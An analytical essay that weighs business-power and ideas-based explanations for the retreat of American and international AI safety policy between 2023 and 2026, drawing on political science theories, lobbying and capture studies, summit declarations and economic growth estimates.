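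Other scholars doubted that business had so much power over governments. In *Structural Dependence of the State on Capital*, Przeworski and Wallerstein (1988) found in a formal model that a government could redistribute income almost as it liked without reducing investment, if it used the right taxes and transfers. In a simplified example, a company can spend $100 on a machine that will bring in $120 next year, a return of 20%. The government introduces a 25% tax but lets the company deduct whatever it invests. The machine now costs the company $75 after tax and brings in $90 after tax, which is still a return of 20%.

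The tax can discourage investment before it takes effect. If the government announces it this year and introduces it next year, the company gets no deduction for the $100 it spends now and keeps only $90, so it would do better to wait. Przeworski and Wallerstein concluded that governments may depend on investors while a policy is expected but not yet in force, even if the policy would do no harm once it took effect.

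Governments seem to respond to weak investment. Swank (1992), in *Politics and the Structural Dependence of the State in Democratic Capitalist Nations*, studied 16 rich democracies from 1965 to 1984 and found that low business investment went with cuts in corporate taxes, especially during economic crises. This seems to conflict with Block's expectation that a severe slump would free governments from business, though no slump in those years was as deep as the Great Depression. Swank's evidence also comes from governments trying to revive weak investment, whereas American officials in 2025 were protecting a boom.

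### Lobbying and quiet politics

Structural power, which comes from officials' fear of losing investment, differs from instrumental power, which firms gain by lobbying, giving money and placing supporters in government jobs. Hacker and Pierson's *Business Power and Social Policy* (2002) separates the two in a study of the early American welfare state. Fear of losing investment may lead officials to rule out an option, but it doesn't determine how they word a law, and firms need lobbyists to influence the wording. Firms with enough structural power may hardly need to lobby, so a surge in lobbying can mean that firms lack enough of it.

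Hacker and Pierson also treat structural power as variable. It depends on whether officials believe that firms will withhold investment, and on whether the policy would reduce profits. If the policy would hurt some companies and help others, officials get a mixed signal. Firms are strongest against small jurisdictions, because a company can move to another state more easily than to another country.

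Before the 1930s, American states hesitated to create welfare programmes because they feared that employers would leave. The Great Depression shifted those decisions to the federal government, and Congress passed the Social Security Act in 1935 even though employers resisted it. Employers later softened the Act's effects, but its broad framework survived.

Public attention can limit business power too. *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (Culpepper, 2011) studies the rules on company takeovers in France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands. Many people can lose their jobs in a takeover, but voters rarely think about the rules and politicians mostly leave them alone. Managers got the rules they wanted because they lobbied skillfully and legislators deferred to them. Culpepper considers both much more important than campaign donations.

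The chapter *Business Power and Democratic Politics* reduces the book to one finding, that business loses influence as an issue becomes more salient, meaning that the public notices it and cares about it more. *Quiet politics* (2011), a commentary on the book, gives the example of conflicts of interest in accounting firms, a dull technical subject until the scandal at the energy company Enron. After that, the firms could no longer settle it quietly.

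### Why was there any safety policy in 2023?

To explain both the growth of safety policy and its retreat, the theory that governments depend on AI investment has to identify something that changed in between. Google, Microsoft and Amazon were already among the world's largest companies in 2023, when Biden signed Order 14110. If governments could not risk offending such firms, he should not have signed it. Earlier research on business power had a similar problem. Culpepper (2015), in *Structural power and political science in the post-crisis era*, notes that researchers struggled to reconcile the state's supposed dependence on business with how often business lost.

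Dependence on AI investment is a weaker explanation for the retreat if the policies of 2023 never threatened AI companies. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argues that the vast majority of safety efforts were voluntary and led by industry. Scale AI, for example, worked with the US AI Safety Institute on evaluating models. Writing a report about a training run also costs very little compared with the run itself. If the rules cost companies almost nothing, officials had no reason to fear losing investment, and removing the rules would attract little more of it.

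Przeworski and Wallerstein's point about anticipated policies suggests that investors may have worried less about the reporting duty than about what might follow it, such as the licences that senators discussed in 2023. Policies that were still only plans did fare badly, including Commerce's reporting rule, Britain's promised law and the EU's liability directive. The EU's Omnibus likewise delayed rules that had not yet taken effect and left most of those already in force unchanged.

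But governments can abandon a plan more easily than they can repeal a law, so the same pattern could have appeared even if investment had played no part.

### How much growth came from AI?

AI investment grew after 2023. In September 2025 Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who had advised Obama, calculated that without data centres and related technology the American economy would have grown at an annual rate of only 0.1% in the first half of the year (Lichtenberg 2025, *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half*, Fortune). Information-processing equipment and software made up only 4% of GDP but accounted for 92% of its growth in that period.

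A small part of the economy can supply most of its growth if it expands quickly enough. A category worth 4% of GDP that grows by 25% in a year adds one percentage point to GDP growth (0.04 × 25). The whole economy was growing by less than 2%, so one point would be more than half of the total.

Furman said the country would probably have grown without the AI boom. He said interest rates and electricity prices would have been lower and other industries would have expanded more, which very roughly might have replaced about half of what AI contributed (Fortune, 2025).

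Imports reduce the contribution further. GDP counts only what a country produces, so when an American company buys a foreign chip, the purchase is added as investment and then subtracted as an import. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) found that in the first three quarters of 2025, spending on AI and other information technology gave total demand an outsized boost but contributed less to GDP growth after subtracting imports.

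In November 2026, Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's main model of the economy to estimate how the country would have fared without the data centres. He estimated that they had raised GDP by only about 0.3%. Including the rise in share prices that came with them, the effect was about 0.6%, and unemployment was about 0.3 percentage points lower. The economy was already near full employment, so much of the extra demand led to higher interest rates, which discouraged other investment such as housing. Furman cautions that these results come from one model and are not definitive.

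Recent growth figures fit this account. The US economy grew at an annual rate of 3.4% in the third quarter of 2026 (Rainey, 2026, *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*). Investment in computers and related equipment rose at a rate of 37.4%, while housing investment fell by 3.3%. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a paper by Federal Reserve staff (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), finds that AI's effects on productivity and jobs are small so far.

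The United States therefore depended on AI much less than the headlines of 2025 suggested. The theory can still hold, because it depends on whether officials believe that a reform will drive investment away, as Duck of Minerva's *Structural Power in Latin America* (2016) points out. Even the IMF (2026), in its magazine, called AI increasingly a driver of economic growth. Officials were also thinking about future investment. Brookings' *Financing the AI buildout* (2026) estimates that data centres could require investment worth 3.6% of GDP every year through 2032, with a growing share financed by debt.

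The timing is a bigger problem for the theory. The Republicans had promised to repeal Biden's order more than a year before Furman published his first calculation. Companies also increased spending on data centres in 2024, while the order was in force, so officials had little evidence that the order discouraged such spending. The boom more plausibly influenced Trump's later decisions, such as his December 2025 order against state AI laws.

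### Who feared losing investment?

European governments feared missing out on an AI investment boom, whereas the United States already had one that it might lose. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) mention signs of this fear in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*. Ursula von der Leyen called for deregulation, and German authorities discussed withdrawing laws to keep the country attractive to technology companies. Macron's emphasis on investment at the Paris summit also fits this concern.

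A company's threat to build elsewhere is most credible before it has built anything, which would make Europe vulnerable. But Europe also has hundreds of millions of customers, who stay there wherever a company builds. Culpepper (2016), in *Structural Power and Contemporary Politics*, argues that firms also depend on states, because they need access to markets that states regulate. This could help explain why the EU postponed and trimmed its rules instead of abolishing them, though the difficulty of amending EU law explains that at least as well.

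Hacker and Pierson's argument implies that the American states should have been the least willing to regulate, since a company can leave California for Texas without leaving the country. Instead, California, New York and Illinois passed laws on frontier models while Washington retreated. Employers in the early twentieth century benefited from leaving policy to the states, but many AI companies and investors wanted Washington to overrule the states.

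A defender of the theory could reply that, for these laws, where a company has its offices matters less than where it does business. Leaving California would do little to help a company avoid SB 53 if it still wanted Californian customers, and publishing a safety framework costs little. Colorado fits the theory better, because its old law put wider duties on companies and some people there worried that technology firms would stay away. But if low-cost rules don't deter firms, the theory also doesn't explain why Trump removed Biden's rules, which cost companies little too.

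### What companies did with their money

Lobbying is easier to measure than governments' fear of losing investment. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) cites figures showing that the number of lobbyists working on AI rose by 120% between 2022 and 2023, and that industry organisations hired 85% of them. The increase came in the year when safety policy grew fastest, so lobbyists either failed to stop it or were mostly trying to shape it.

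According to *Capitol Hill Climbing* (Hillier, 2026), eight of the largest technology firms, including Meta, Alphabet, OpenAI and Microsoft, spent $71 million on federal lobbying in 2025. Axios' *How AI swallowed tech lobbying in 2025* (2026) reports that AI displaced long-running fights over privacy and social media content. Discussion of regulating companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic largely gave way to the White House's wish to see them succeed. If that is right, the administration needed little persuading from lobbyists.

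Companies and their owners also gave money to politicians. Birhane and colleagues report that Amazon, Google, Meta and Apple each gave $1 million in support of Trump, and that Elon Musk gave $250 million to groups backing him before the 2024 election. These donations may have bought access, but they don't explain a repeal Republicans had already promised.

In the 2026 congressional elections, AI money went to both sides of the debate over AI regulation through super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future wants light national rules that would override state laws. Its backers include OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Public First wants stronger oversight and received at least $20 million from Anthropic.

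The anonymous blog extrasmall0 gives that figure and says that Leading the Future had $39 million in the bank. The blog is a weak source, but Birhane and colleagues also report pledges of tens of millions of dollars for the pro-industry side. According to Hillier, the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC, Fairshake, had raised $193 million, so AI companies' contributions were not unusually large.

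A group connected to Leading the Future spent $1.5 million attacking Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. According to the blog, neither side's advertisements mentioned AI. If Culpepper is right that public attention weakens business, opponents of regulation have good reason to avoid the subject. It is more surprising that Public First also avoided it, because supporters of stricter rules should gain from attention. Perhaps both sides concluded that other subjects would win more votes.

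Altman requested regulation in 2023 and resisted it in 2025. This change may not have been only a response to Trump, because in August 2024, before the election, OpenAI wrote to Senator Wiener opposing SB 1047 and arguing that the federal government should deal with the safety of frontier models.

OpenAI's preferences may have changed less than its statements because, as Hacker and Pierson argue, companies often ask for what they think they can get. When new rules seemed likely in 2023, a single federal system may have looked like the best available outcome. By 2025 the company could hope to avoid almost all binding rules. Some critics had suspected from the start that OpenAI wanted licences to keep out smaller competitors.

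### Two studies of regulatory capture

Those critics were accusing OpenAI of regulatory capture. Wei and colleagues use the term only for cases in which industry influence produces a policy that harms the public interest, so it covers neither a harmful policy that companies didn't influence nor a good policy they helped write. The traditional theory is about established firms that support strict rules to block newcomers, but Wei and colleagues also count pressure for weak rules or none.

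A 2024 study drew on interviews with 17 AI policy experts from universities, government and civil society, and listed 15 ways companies influence policy, from lobbying and campaign donations to funding academics. In 15 of the interviews, experts described companies setting the agenda, for example by spreading arguments against regulation or steering discussion towards particular risks. Thirteen raised lobbying and other direct advocacy, ten mentioned influence through academics and nine mentioned companies' control over information that officials needed. The experts mainly worried that regulatory capture would lead to weak regulation or none, as happened at US federal level the following year. But the study records what 17 people outside the industry believed, so it can't show how much difference the companies made.

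Birhane and colleagues defined 27 mechanisms of capture in five groups and looked for them in 100 news articles. They had collected 25 of the articles themselves, and the other 75 were Reuters stories published around the Bletchley, Seoul and Paris summits. They counted 249 instances of capture, most often attempts to shape public debate and evasion of existing law. In 49 articles they also found arguments used to justify capture. The most common, in 16 articles, was that regulation stifles innovation.

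The Reuters articles from early 2025, around the Paris summit, contained an average of about three mechanisms each, compared with about two in the earlier periods. This fits a rise in business influence just as governments were retreating. However, only 33 articles came from that period, and the researchers selected stories partly by words in the headlines, such as "OpenAI", "Musk" and "Meta". Reporters may also have become more alert to the subject.

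The results depended heavily on how the researchers chose the articles. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles from their own collection but in only 3% of the Reuters sample. Two people read each of the 100 articles separately, and at first they identified exactly the same mechanisms in only 21 and had none in common in 35. They then settled their disagreements by discussion and dropped cases where they could not agree. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge these limits and say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs. Their study is a useful catalogue of tactics but offers little evidence about what caused the retreat.

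Hacker and Pierson warn against treating companies' approval of a policy as proof that they brought it about. AI companies liked the revocation of Order 14110, but Trump might have revoked the order even if they had all stayed silent.

### Cases the theory finds difficult

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against the ban on state AI laws, although the House of Representatives had already passed it and many AI companies and investors wanted it. The vote is a problem for any theory of business power, especially because it came at the end of the half-year in which AI investment supplied nearly all the country's growth, when senators had the most reason to fear upsetting investors. Jackson (2025), in *Developing or Using Artificial Intelligence?*, suggests that the 99 senators may each have had a different reason for their vote.

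A believer in structural power could answer that senators had no investment to protect, because state laws had not stopped anyone from building data centres. Hacker and Pierson also argue that the range of options under discussion matters more than which option wins. In 2023 senators discussed licences and a new federal regulator. In 2025 they voted on whether to forbid the states to regulate. Companies lost that vote, but the debate had moved a long way towards what they wanted.

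The first reply is convincing. The second accurately describes the change in Congress but does not show that fear of losing investment caused it. Taken too far, the second reply's reasoning would make every defeat for business count as evidence of its hidden strength.

AI companies have also disagreed with one another about regulation. In 2024 Anthropic told Newsom that the benefits of the amended SB 1047 probably outweighed its costs, while OpenAI and Meta opposed the bill. In 2025 Anthropic supported SB 53. Hacker and Pierson would expect such divisions to weaken the signal that officials receive from business. Believers in structural power can reply that officials watch investment rather than public statements, and companies on both sides kept investing heavily. But that investment weakens their case, because a company that keeps building while asking for stricter rules is good evidence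 that the rules would not drive investment away.

The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic fits the theory worst. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

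Culpepper's idea of mutual dependence best explains how a government can depend on an industry and still punish one company in it. The American government could not let the country's largest banks fail, but those banks made most of their money in the United States and needed the goodwill of its regulators. The government could therefore punish one bank while depending on the banks as a group. AI may be similar. The government wants the industry's investment, but it can risk a quarrel with one company because OpenAI and Google sell competing models.

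This is a reasonable defence, but it narrows what the theory can explain. A government willing to damage a leading AI company over the terms of its military work can hardly have been too afraid to ask it for a quarterly report. The dispute was also an unusual conflict between business and the state, because the company, not the government, wanted limits on the use of AI.

### When the rules would come back

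On this theory, governments go easy on AI companies because they hope for more investment, so the companies' advantage should shrink as that hope fades. Data centres can't be moved, so officials can demand more of companies once most of the building is finished, though Brookings estimates that heavy spending could continue until 2032. Companies' threat to build elsewhere could lose credibility sooner if they keep building in California, New York and Illinois under the new state laws.

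A crash in AI investment would have less predictable effects. Block would expect companies to lose their veto if the crash led to a depression. But Furman's model suggests that if the building boom ended and the gains in share prices disappeared, the economy would lose roughly what it had gained, 0.6% of GDP, only faster. That is much milder than a depression, and Swank's data suggest that governments offer business more concessions in an ordinary crisis.

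Divisions among companies could help bring back safety rules more directly. A politician who wants stricter rules can point to Anthropic as proof that a leading developer can accept them. But these divisions have limited influence, and Trump softened his June 2026 order on AI after calls from industry.

Greater public attention would matter most if Culpepper is right. In *Can corporate scandals reinvigorate democracy?*, Grossmann (2026) interviews him and the Harvard political scientist Taeku Lee about their book *Billionaire Backlash* and how scandals lead to regulation. In survey experiments across six countries, people who read real news stories about corporate scandals generally wanted more regulation than people who did not. Stories that focused on individual victims worked no better than plain accounts of what the company had done.

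The Dodd-Frank Act, the American financial reform law of 2010, shows how this can work. Republicans were blocking the bill when Senator Carl Levin publicised emails in which Goldman Sachs employees disparaged investments that the bank was selling to its clients. Republicans still disliked the bill, but they did not want to defend Goldman Sachs on television, and they stopped blocking it within days.

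The failure of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX did not lead to such reform. Nearly everyone agreed that its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had committed fraud. But left-leaning news outlets mostly blamed weak regulation, while right-leaning ones blamed Bankman-Fried, who was a large Democratic donor. An AI scandal could divide the public in the same way, particularly if the company at fault already had a reputation for favouring one party.

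It also matters whether a bill is ready when public attention rises. When Edward Snowden revealed American mass surveillance in 2013, the European Parliament was already debating a privacy law that lobbyists had been weakening, and legislators made it much tougher. The United States had no bill ready, and by the time officials had drafted one, public anger had faded. State laws on frontier models now give Congress some text to work from. Leicht warns in *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics* that rising attention could fizzle out without a popular proposal.

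Attention to AI was rising in 2026. Schneier, in *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge*, expected AI to become an important election issue and argued that Trump's order against state AI laws served economic elites at the expense of consumer protection. Collyns (2026), in *Data Centers*, reported that local people were also objecting to data centres. But this opposition is more likely to produce rules on where companies may build data centres, or who pays for their electricity, than rules on testing frontier models.

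New safety rules would also need protection after the public lost interest. In 2018 Congress exempted more banks from parts of the Dodd-Frank Act, including Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in 2023. Alastair Mactaggart, a Californian property developer, pushed for a state privacy law that passed in 2018, and technology companies immediately began trying to weaken it. So in 2020 he put a new version to a referendum, with a clause that let legislators strengthen the law but not weaken it, and about 56% of voters approved. Congress cannot bind its successors in this way, so a federal AI safety law would need committed defenders in the Senate long after the scandal that produced it.

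## Did a change in ideas drive the retreat?

Governments that depend on the same companies can still adopt different policies, because their officials may disagree about which problem to solve. Biden's officials and Trump's both wanted American companies to lead the world in AI. Biden's thought the government also needed to know what the most capable models could do, while Trump's thought the government mostly got in the way. Some political scientists treat beliefs like these as a cause of policy in their own right. It is hard to show, though, that officials really held the beliefs and weren't just using them to justify what they or the companies wanted anyway.

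### How one set of ideas replaces another

Peter Hall adapted his theory of how the largest of his three orders of policy change happens from Thomas Kuhn, a historian of science. Kuhn argued that scientists work within a shared framework, or paradigm, and replace it only after finding too many results it can't explain. Hall defined a policy paradigm as the framework of ideas that sets a policy's goals and tools and defines the problem. Officials rarely examine this framework as a whole, because it shapes the words they use at work.

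His case was Britain's switch from Keynesian to monetarist economics. Keynesians thought that market economies were unstable and that governments should adjust taxes and spending to keep unemployment down. Monetarists thought the economy was fairly stable if left alone, and blamed inflation on governments that let the money supply grow too fast. Because the two sides disagreed about how the economy worked, they could not agree on which figures would settle the argument.

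In the early 1970s inflation and unemployment rose together, which Keynesian theory could not easily explain. Hall calls such events anomalies. Governments first tried to stretch the old approach, for example by negotiating limits on pay rises with the trade unions. That removed one of Keynesianism's attractions, the promise that a government could manage the economy without interfering in individual firms. The Treasury also made bad mistakes. In March 1974 it raised taxes on companies without understanding how the jump in oil prices was affecting them, and by the autumn it had to give them emergency relief.

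As these failures accumulated, politicians stopped trusting the Treasury's judgment. Members of Parliament forced it to release its secret economic model in 1976, and newspapers, City firms and new research institutes began to offer competing advice. In opposition, Margaret Thatcher took up monetarism as a cure for inflation. The theory also gave the Conservatives new arguments for two things they already favoured, cutting public spending and weakening the unions. Most British economists were still Keynesians, so she was not following expert opinion. After winning the 1979 election, she put monetarists on the cabinet's economic committees, hired one from outside as the Treasury's chief economic adviser and promoted sympathetic civil servants. By 1982 the Treasury and the Bank of England had changed how they worked.

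Hall's best evidence that the ideas mattered is a comparison with Edward Heath, the Conservative prime minister from 1970 to 1974. Heath had also promised lower inflation, lower taxes and a smaller state, but he reversed course when unemployment rose. Thatcher faced similar pressure in a recession and kept her policies. She had learned from Heath's experience, but she also had a worked-out theory that gave her reasons not to reverse course, whereas Heath had only Keynesian advice to spend.

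Later work complicates Hall's theory. Blyth's *Paradigms and Paradox* (2013) points out that Hall combines two accounts of learning. In one, people revise their beliefs as evidence comes in. In the other, whoever has authority decides what the evidence means, so a paradigm could survive serious failures as long as its supporters stay in charge. Pemberton and Oliver's *Learning and change in 20th-century British economic policy* argues that a failed paradigm need not give way to a completely new one, and that arguments inside the administration can matter as much as elections. Carstensen's *Of Paradigms and Power* describes gradual change after Thatcher. Tony Blair and Gordon Brown reinterpreted the dominant free-market ideas to justify a growing state that would improve health and education, while David Cameron and George Osborne used the same ideas to shrink it.

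### Talk among officials and talk to the public

Vivien Schmidt, an American political scientist, calls her approach discursive institutionalism. She studies what policymakers believe and how they persuade each other and the public to believe it. She distinguishes coordinative discourse, in which officials, experts and lobbyists work out a policy, from communicative discourse, in which politicians explain and defend it to the public.

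In 2025, what politicians told the public about AI changed much more than what specialists said to each other. Vance told the Paris summit that he had not come to discuss safety, and Lutnick attacked the old AI Safety Institute when he renamed it, but its staff went on discussing cyberattacks, biological weapons and test methods with developers. Schmidt's distinction between these two kinds of talk helps explain why the names and declared goals of American policy changed more than the testing did, since a president can change what he tells voters without changing the specialists' discussions. But it doesn't explain why politicians wanted to talk differently.

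Carstensen and Schmidt together proposed three ways in which ideas can give people power:

- Power through ideas is the ability to persuade. A company that convinces a senator that licences would help China has this kind of power.
- Power over ideas is the ability to decide which ideas get a hearing, for instance by shaming people who hold the wrong ones or by refusing to listen to them.
- Power in ideas comes from assumptions so familiar that nobody argues for them, which make some options look unreasonable before anyone has considered them.

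The second kind is the easiest to see in the retreat. Axios' *How AI safety is dying in government* (2025) reported that the American delegation to Paris did not include the AI Safety Institute's staff, and that the administration then targeted the institute in its mass firings of recently hired federal employees. These acts removed the institute's specialists from the discussion without answering their arguments.

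### Baumgartner on the discredited status quo

Baumgartner thinks scholars have paid too much attention to new ideas and too little to the simpler idea that the present policy is unacceptable. His research on lobbying in Washington found that people defending a policy commonly call any change a "risky scheme" that could upset a careful balance. The argument is often reasonable, because most policies are complicated and reforms have unexpected effects. It stops persuading people once nearly everyone agrees that the policy has failed.

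He therefore treats the strength of the existing policy and the appeal of its rival as separate quantities. He takes this from John Padgett's model of budgeting, in which officials weigh new information against their confidence in an earlier estimate. In a simplified version, an official has estimated that a programme needs $100 million, and new evidence points to $200 million. She raises her estimate to $110 million if she gives the old one a weight of 90% (0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 200), and to $150 million if she gives it 50%.

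Baumgartner agrees with Hall that shared ideas keep most policy stable, and he sees Hall's shifts in authority as similar to the changes in policy image and venue in his own theory. But he replaces Hall's three distinct orders of change with a continuum, in which policies that lose more credibility change more.

He also thinks a policy can lose its defenders without a crisis. From the early 1970s, the US Justice Department's antitrust division hired more economists and fewer lawyers. By Ronald Reagan's first term, the economists were senior enough to change policy, and they were able to do so because they had a coherent case and help from his appointees. A failure does not guarantee a change, either. The people responsible may keep their positions because no rival group is ready to replace them, or because they can make everyone afraid of the rivals.

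Biden's AI policy was too new to benefit from the usual caution about change. Nobody could point to a long record of the reporting duty working well, and its opponents could call the duty, rather than its repeal, the risky scheme. In Padgett's terms, officials had little reason to give the existing policy much weight. So Trump could drop it without first showing that it had failed.

### Summit declarations from Bletchley to Delhi

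The declarations from the international AI summits are the clearest record of changing language. CEPA, a think tank on US-European relations, compared them after the fourth summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026. The 2023 Bletchley declaration repeats the words "risk" and "safety" and describes the threats from frontier models. According to CEPA, the Delhi declaration uses neither word. It says that "potential security aspects remain important" and recommends voluntary measures, technical tools and shared guidance.

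| Summit | Main themes | Who supported the declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Risks of frontier models, testing, shared research | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Safety, innovation and inclusivity | Ten countries and the EU, without China |
| Paris, February 2025 | Inclusive and sustainable AI; investment | 61 countries and blocs, including China but not the US or Britain |
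| New Delhi, February 2026 | Access to computing, skills, economic growth | 91 countries, including the US, Britain and China |

The move away from safety was gradual and began at Seoul, six months before Trump's election, which is modest evidence that ideas were changing before the American government did. But the declarations are a better guide to what governments were willing to say together than to what any of them believed. A text that 91 countries can accept is bound to be vaguer than one that 28 negotiated for a meeting about danger. Each host also chose the theme, and India had its own reasons to talk about affordable computing.

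Governments may not have meant the same thing by "safety" even in 2023. Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, examined official AI texts published by the EU, the United States and China from 2023 to 2025. They measured how much more often than chance pairs of words appeared within 15 words of each other. In the European texts, the word most closely tied to "safety" was "health", as in ordinary product law. In the American texts it was "robustness", an engineering term, and in the Chinese texts it was "stability".

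Guo and Zhang conclude that the three governments were regulating different things under one name. That is a strong claim to base on word associations. Their American texts also include Biden's order, so the results in part describe language the US government has since dropped. But if they are even partly right, the agreement at Bletchley was shallower than it looked, and governments had less of a shared paradigm to abandon.

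### What AI executives wrote

In *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, Pérez-Urbina (2025) studied the people who build and fund AI. He defined "techno-supremacy" as excessive trust in technology as the best solution to complex social problems. He listed 19 leading executives and investors, chose the seven who had written most on the subject, and analysed two texts by each, published between 2017 and 2025. The seven were Sam Altman, Dario Amodei, Marc Andreessen, Vinod Khosla, Sundar Pichai, Mustafa Suleyman and Hemant Taneja.

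He marked each sentence that expressed or contradicted the doctrine, and each response to a worry about AI. Strong statements, such as a promise of utopia, counted double. In his worked example, a text of 2,000 words has six sentences presenting technology as the inevitable engine of progress, which count double, and four that overvalue efficiency, which count once. That makes 3 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 8 points per thousand words. If responses brushing off concerns add 2 points and sentences on the other side subtract 5, the text scores 5, which is moderately on the side of the doctrine.

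Five of the seven authors scored higher in their later text than in their earlier one. Pichai, Google's chief executive, scored close to neutral in 2020, when he called for regulation, and strongly in favour of the doctrine by the Paris summit in 2025. Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, was the only author whose score fell after ChatGPT appeared. Thirteen of the 14 texts acknowledged some risk and then justified it or offered a solution, often a technical one. Andreessen's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* acknowledged no risks.

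Three of the four highest-scoring texts appeared before the November 2024 election, Andreessen's in 2023 and Altman's and Khosla's in 2024. So influential people in the industry were already making the case against caution, and Trump's advisers did not have to invent it. The sample is very small, though, and Pérez-Urbina warns that two texts by one author may differ because they were written for different audiences, not because the author's views changed. A chief executive writing for a summit on "action" is likely to be more cheerful than one writing about regulation.

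He also suggests that the prominence of safety in 2023 provoked some of the opposition. Of his 19 executives and investors, only Elon Musk signed the open letter of March 2023 that called for a pause in training the most powerful models. Several of the others later criticised such warnings openly. If he is right, the warnings helped create an organised argument against them.

### AI as a race

The rival idea to safety was that America is in a race with China. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) examines how politicians and companies use this idea to argue against regulation. Abiri, a law professor in China who favours regulation, calls their argument the "Regulation Sacrifice". Its supporters believe that a country should win first and deal with the dangers later, when it can set the terms. Announcing a hearing in May 2025, Senator Ted Cruz argued that America would beat China through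 innovation, not "European-style regulations". Trump's action plan in July was titled *Winning the Race*.

Abiri says the argument works only if a technical lead lasts, rules slow companies down, and moving faster makes a country safer. He doubts all three. On the first, he cites figures showing that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. Even if he is right, a mistaken idea can still change policy, so his criticism does not show how much influence the argument had.

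The idea of an AI race with China predates 2025 and was shared by both parties. In June 2023, the Senate's Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, warned that China could leap ahead and set the rules for AI, in the same speech that launched his plan to regulate it. Biden, in his farewell address, asked for safeguards and said that America, not China, must lead. Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told Congress in 2023 that AI posed grave threats to national security within two to three years, and that a pause would hand power to America's adversaries.

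Officials could therefore believe in the race and still want to test models. Both parties accepted that America must lead, which gave this assumption what Carstensen and Schmidt call power in ideas. It ruled out a pause but not a reporting duty. Trump's officials also believed that even light duties were a handicap, and this belief separates 2025 from 2023.

Hall thought that full paradigms exist mainly in technical fields run by long-serving experts, and that elsewhere a metaphor such as the "war on drugs" may guide policy more loosely. "The AI race" looks like such a metaphor. It gives officials a goal and a rival, but no theory of which models are dangerous or how a government would identify them.

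### Had "safety" become a toxic word?

Kara Frederick, who had run technology policy at the Heritage Foundation and later became a special assistant to Trump, said in 2024 that the term "AI safety" was "radioactive in some very conservative circles". She did not oppose all rules, since she also thought that leaving other technology unregulated had not worked. Ritchie and colleagues connect the American institute's new name to this hostility. They suggest that Britain renamed its own institute partly to match its allies' language, and they think the British institute's basic aims did not change.

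The word "safety" had picked up associations that had little to do with weapons or hacking. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, complained that left-wing elites were imposing their views on the public, and many conservatives heard "safety" as a cover for policing speech. Biden's order had made that interpretation easier by covering bias and catastrophic risk in one document. On this view, officials dropped the word partly to protect the safety work, and the survival of the testing office supports this.

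But the damage was partial and temporary. Platformer's *How some Republicans changed their minds about AI safety* describes a change of mood on the right in mid-2025, when Congress was considering a ten-year ban on state AI laws. Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* describes a growing movement whose worries include chatbots that exploit children, unemployment, theology and long-term catastrophe. One group in it calls itself the Alliance for Secure AI, so the choice of word still mattered to its founders.

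Replacing "AI safety" with "AI security" may not achieve much by itself. Leicht imagines legislators asking an "AI security" expert how he differs from last year's "AI safety" expert, and says the expert will need a better answer than that Republicans like the sound of the new term.

### Did events discredit safety policy?

In *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, a month after Trump's election, Leicht (2024) made the best case that a change in ideas drove the retreat. In Leicht's account, advocates used the attention that followed ChatGPT to seek rules for dangers that mostly lay in the future. To justify strict rules they needed vivid examples, and AI-designed pathogens were the most vivid. They usually added careful qualifications, but busy politicians remembered only the frightening scenario. When studies then suggested that existing models gave limited help with biological weapons,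 advocates who had relied on the example lost credibility.

Rules aimed at future dangers also have a political weakness, because companies bear the costs at once while nobody's life gets visibly better. Politico's *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand* gives an example. In 2023 Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, said that advanced AI had "freaked out" even him, and he called for regulation. By 2024 he was co-chair of the House task force on AI and wanted to know exactly which harm a law would prevent. He changed his position before the election, and he belonged to the party that had written the safety policy. But the article is about a lobbying campaign by IBM, Meta and others, so lobbyists as well as evidence may have made him more sceptical.

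The reply is that the warnings were mostly about models that did not yet exist. Testing GPT-4 and finding little danger did not show that its successors would be harmless, and the institutes and the reporting duty were meant to find out whether they were. Ritchie and colleagues' summary of the evidence up to early 2025 reports that models at the level of GPT-4 could slightly improve a layperson's ability to carry out a biological attack, but not an expert's. OpenAI rated its later o1 and o3 models as a "medium" risk, meaning they could give experts meaningful help in making known weapons.

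Leicht accepts that the risks are real but objects to the timing. He concedes that his objection is weaker if dangerous abilities arrive suddenly, without smaller incidents that would have justified acting later. He also counts the safety institutes as the great success of those two years, because they built expertise without provoking much opposition.

Later evidence has supported those who warned about AI, though more for some dangers than others. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards than before because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. This was a precaution and doesn't prove that anyone could make such a weapon with the model's help.

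The evidence on hacking is much stronger. Biden's order had listed the automatic discovery and exploitation of software flaws as one of three main risks. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to beat a small, weakly defended test network built by the UK AI Security Institute. On 1 December the institute reported that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest network without help, though the models' safeguards were off and nobody was defending the network.

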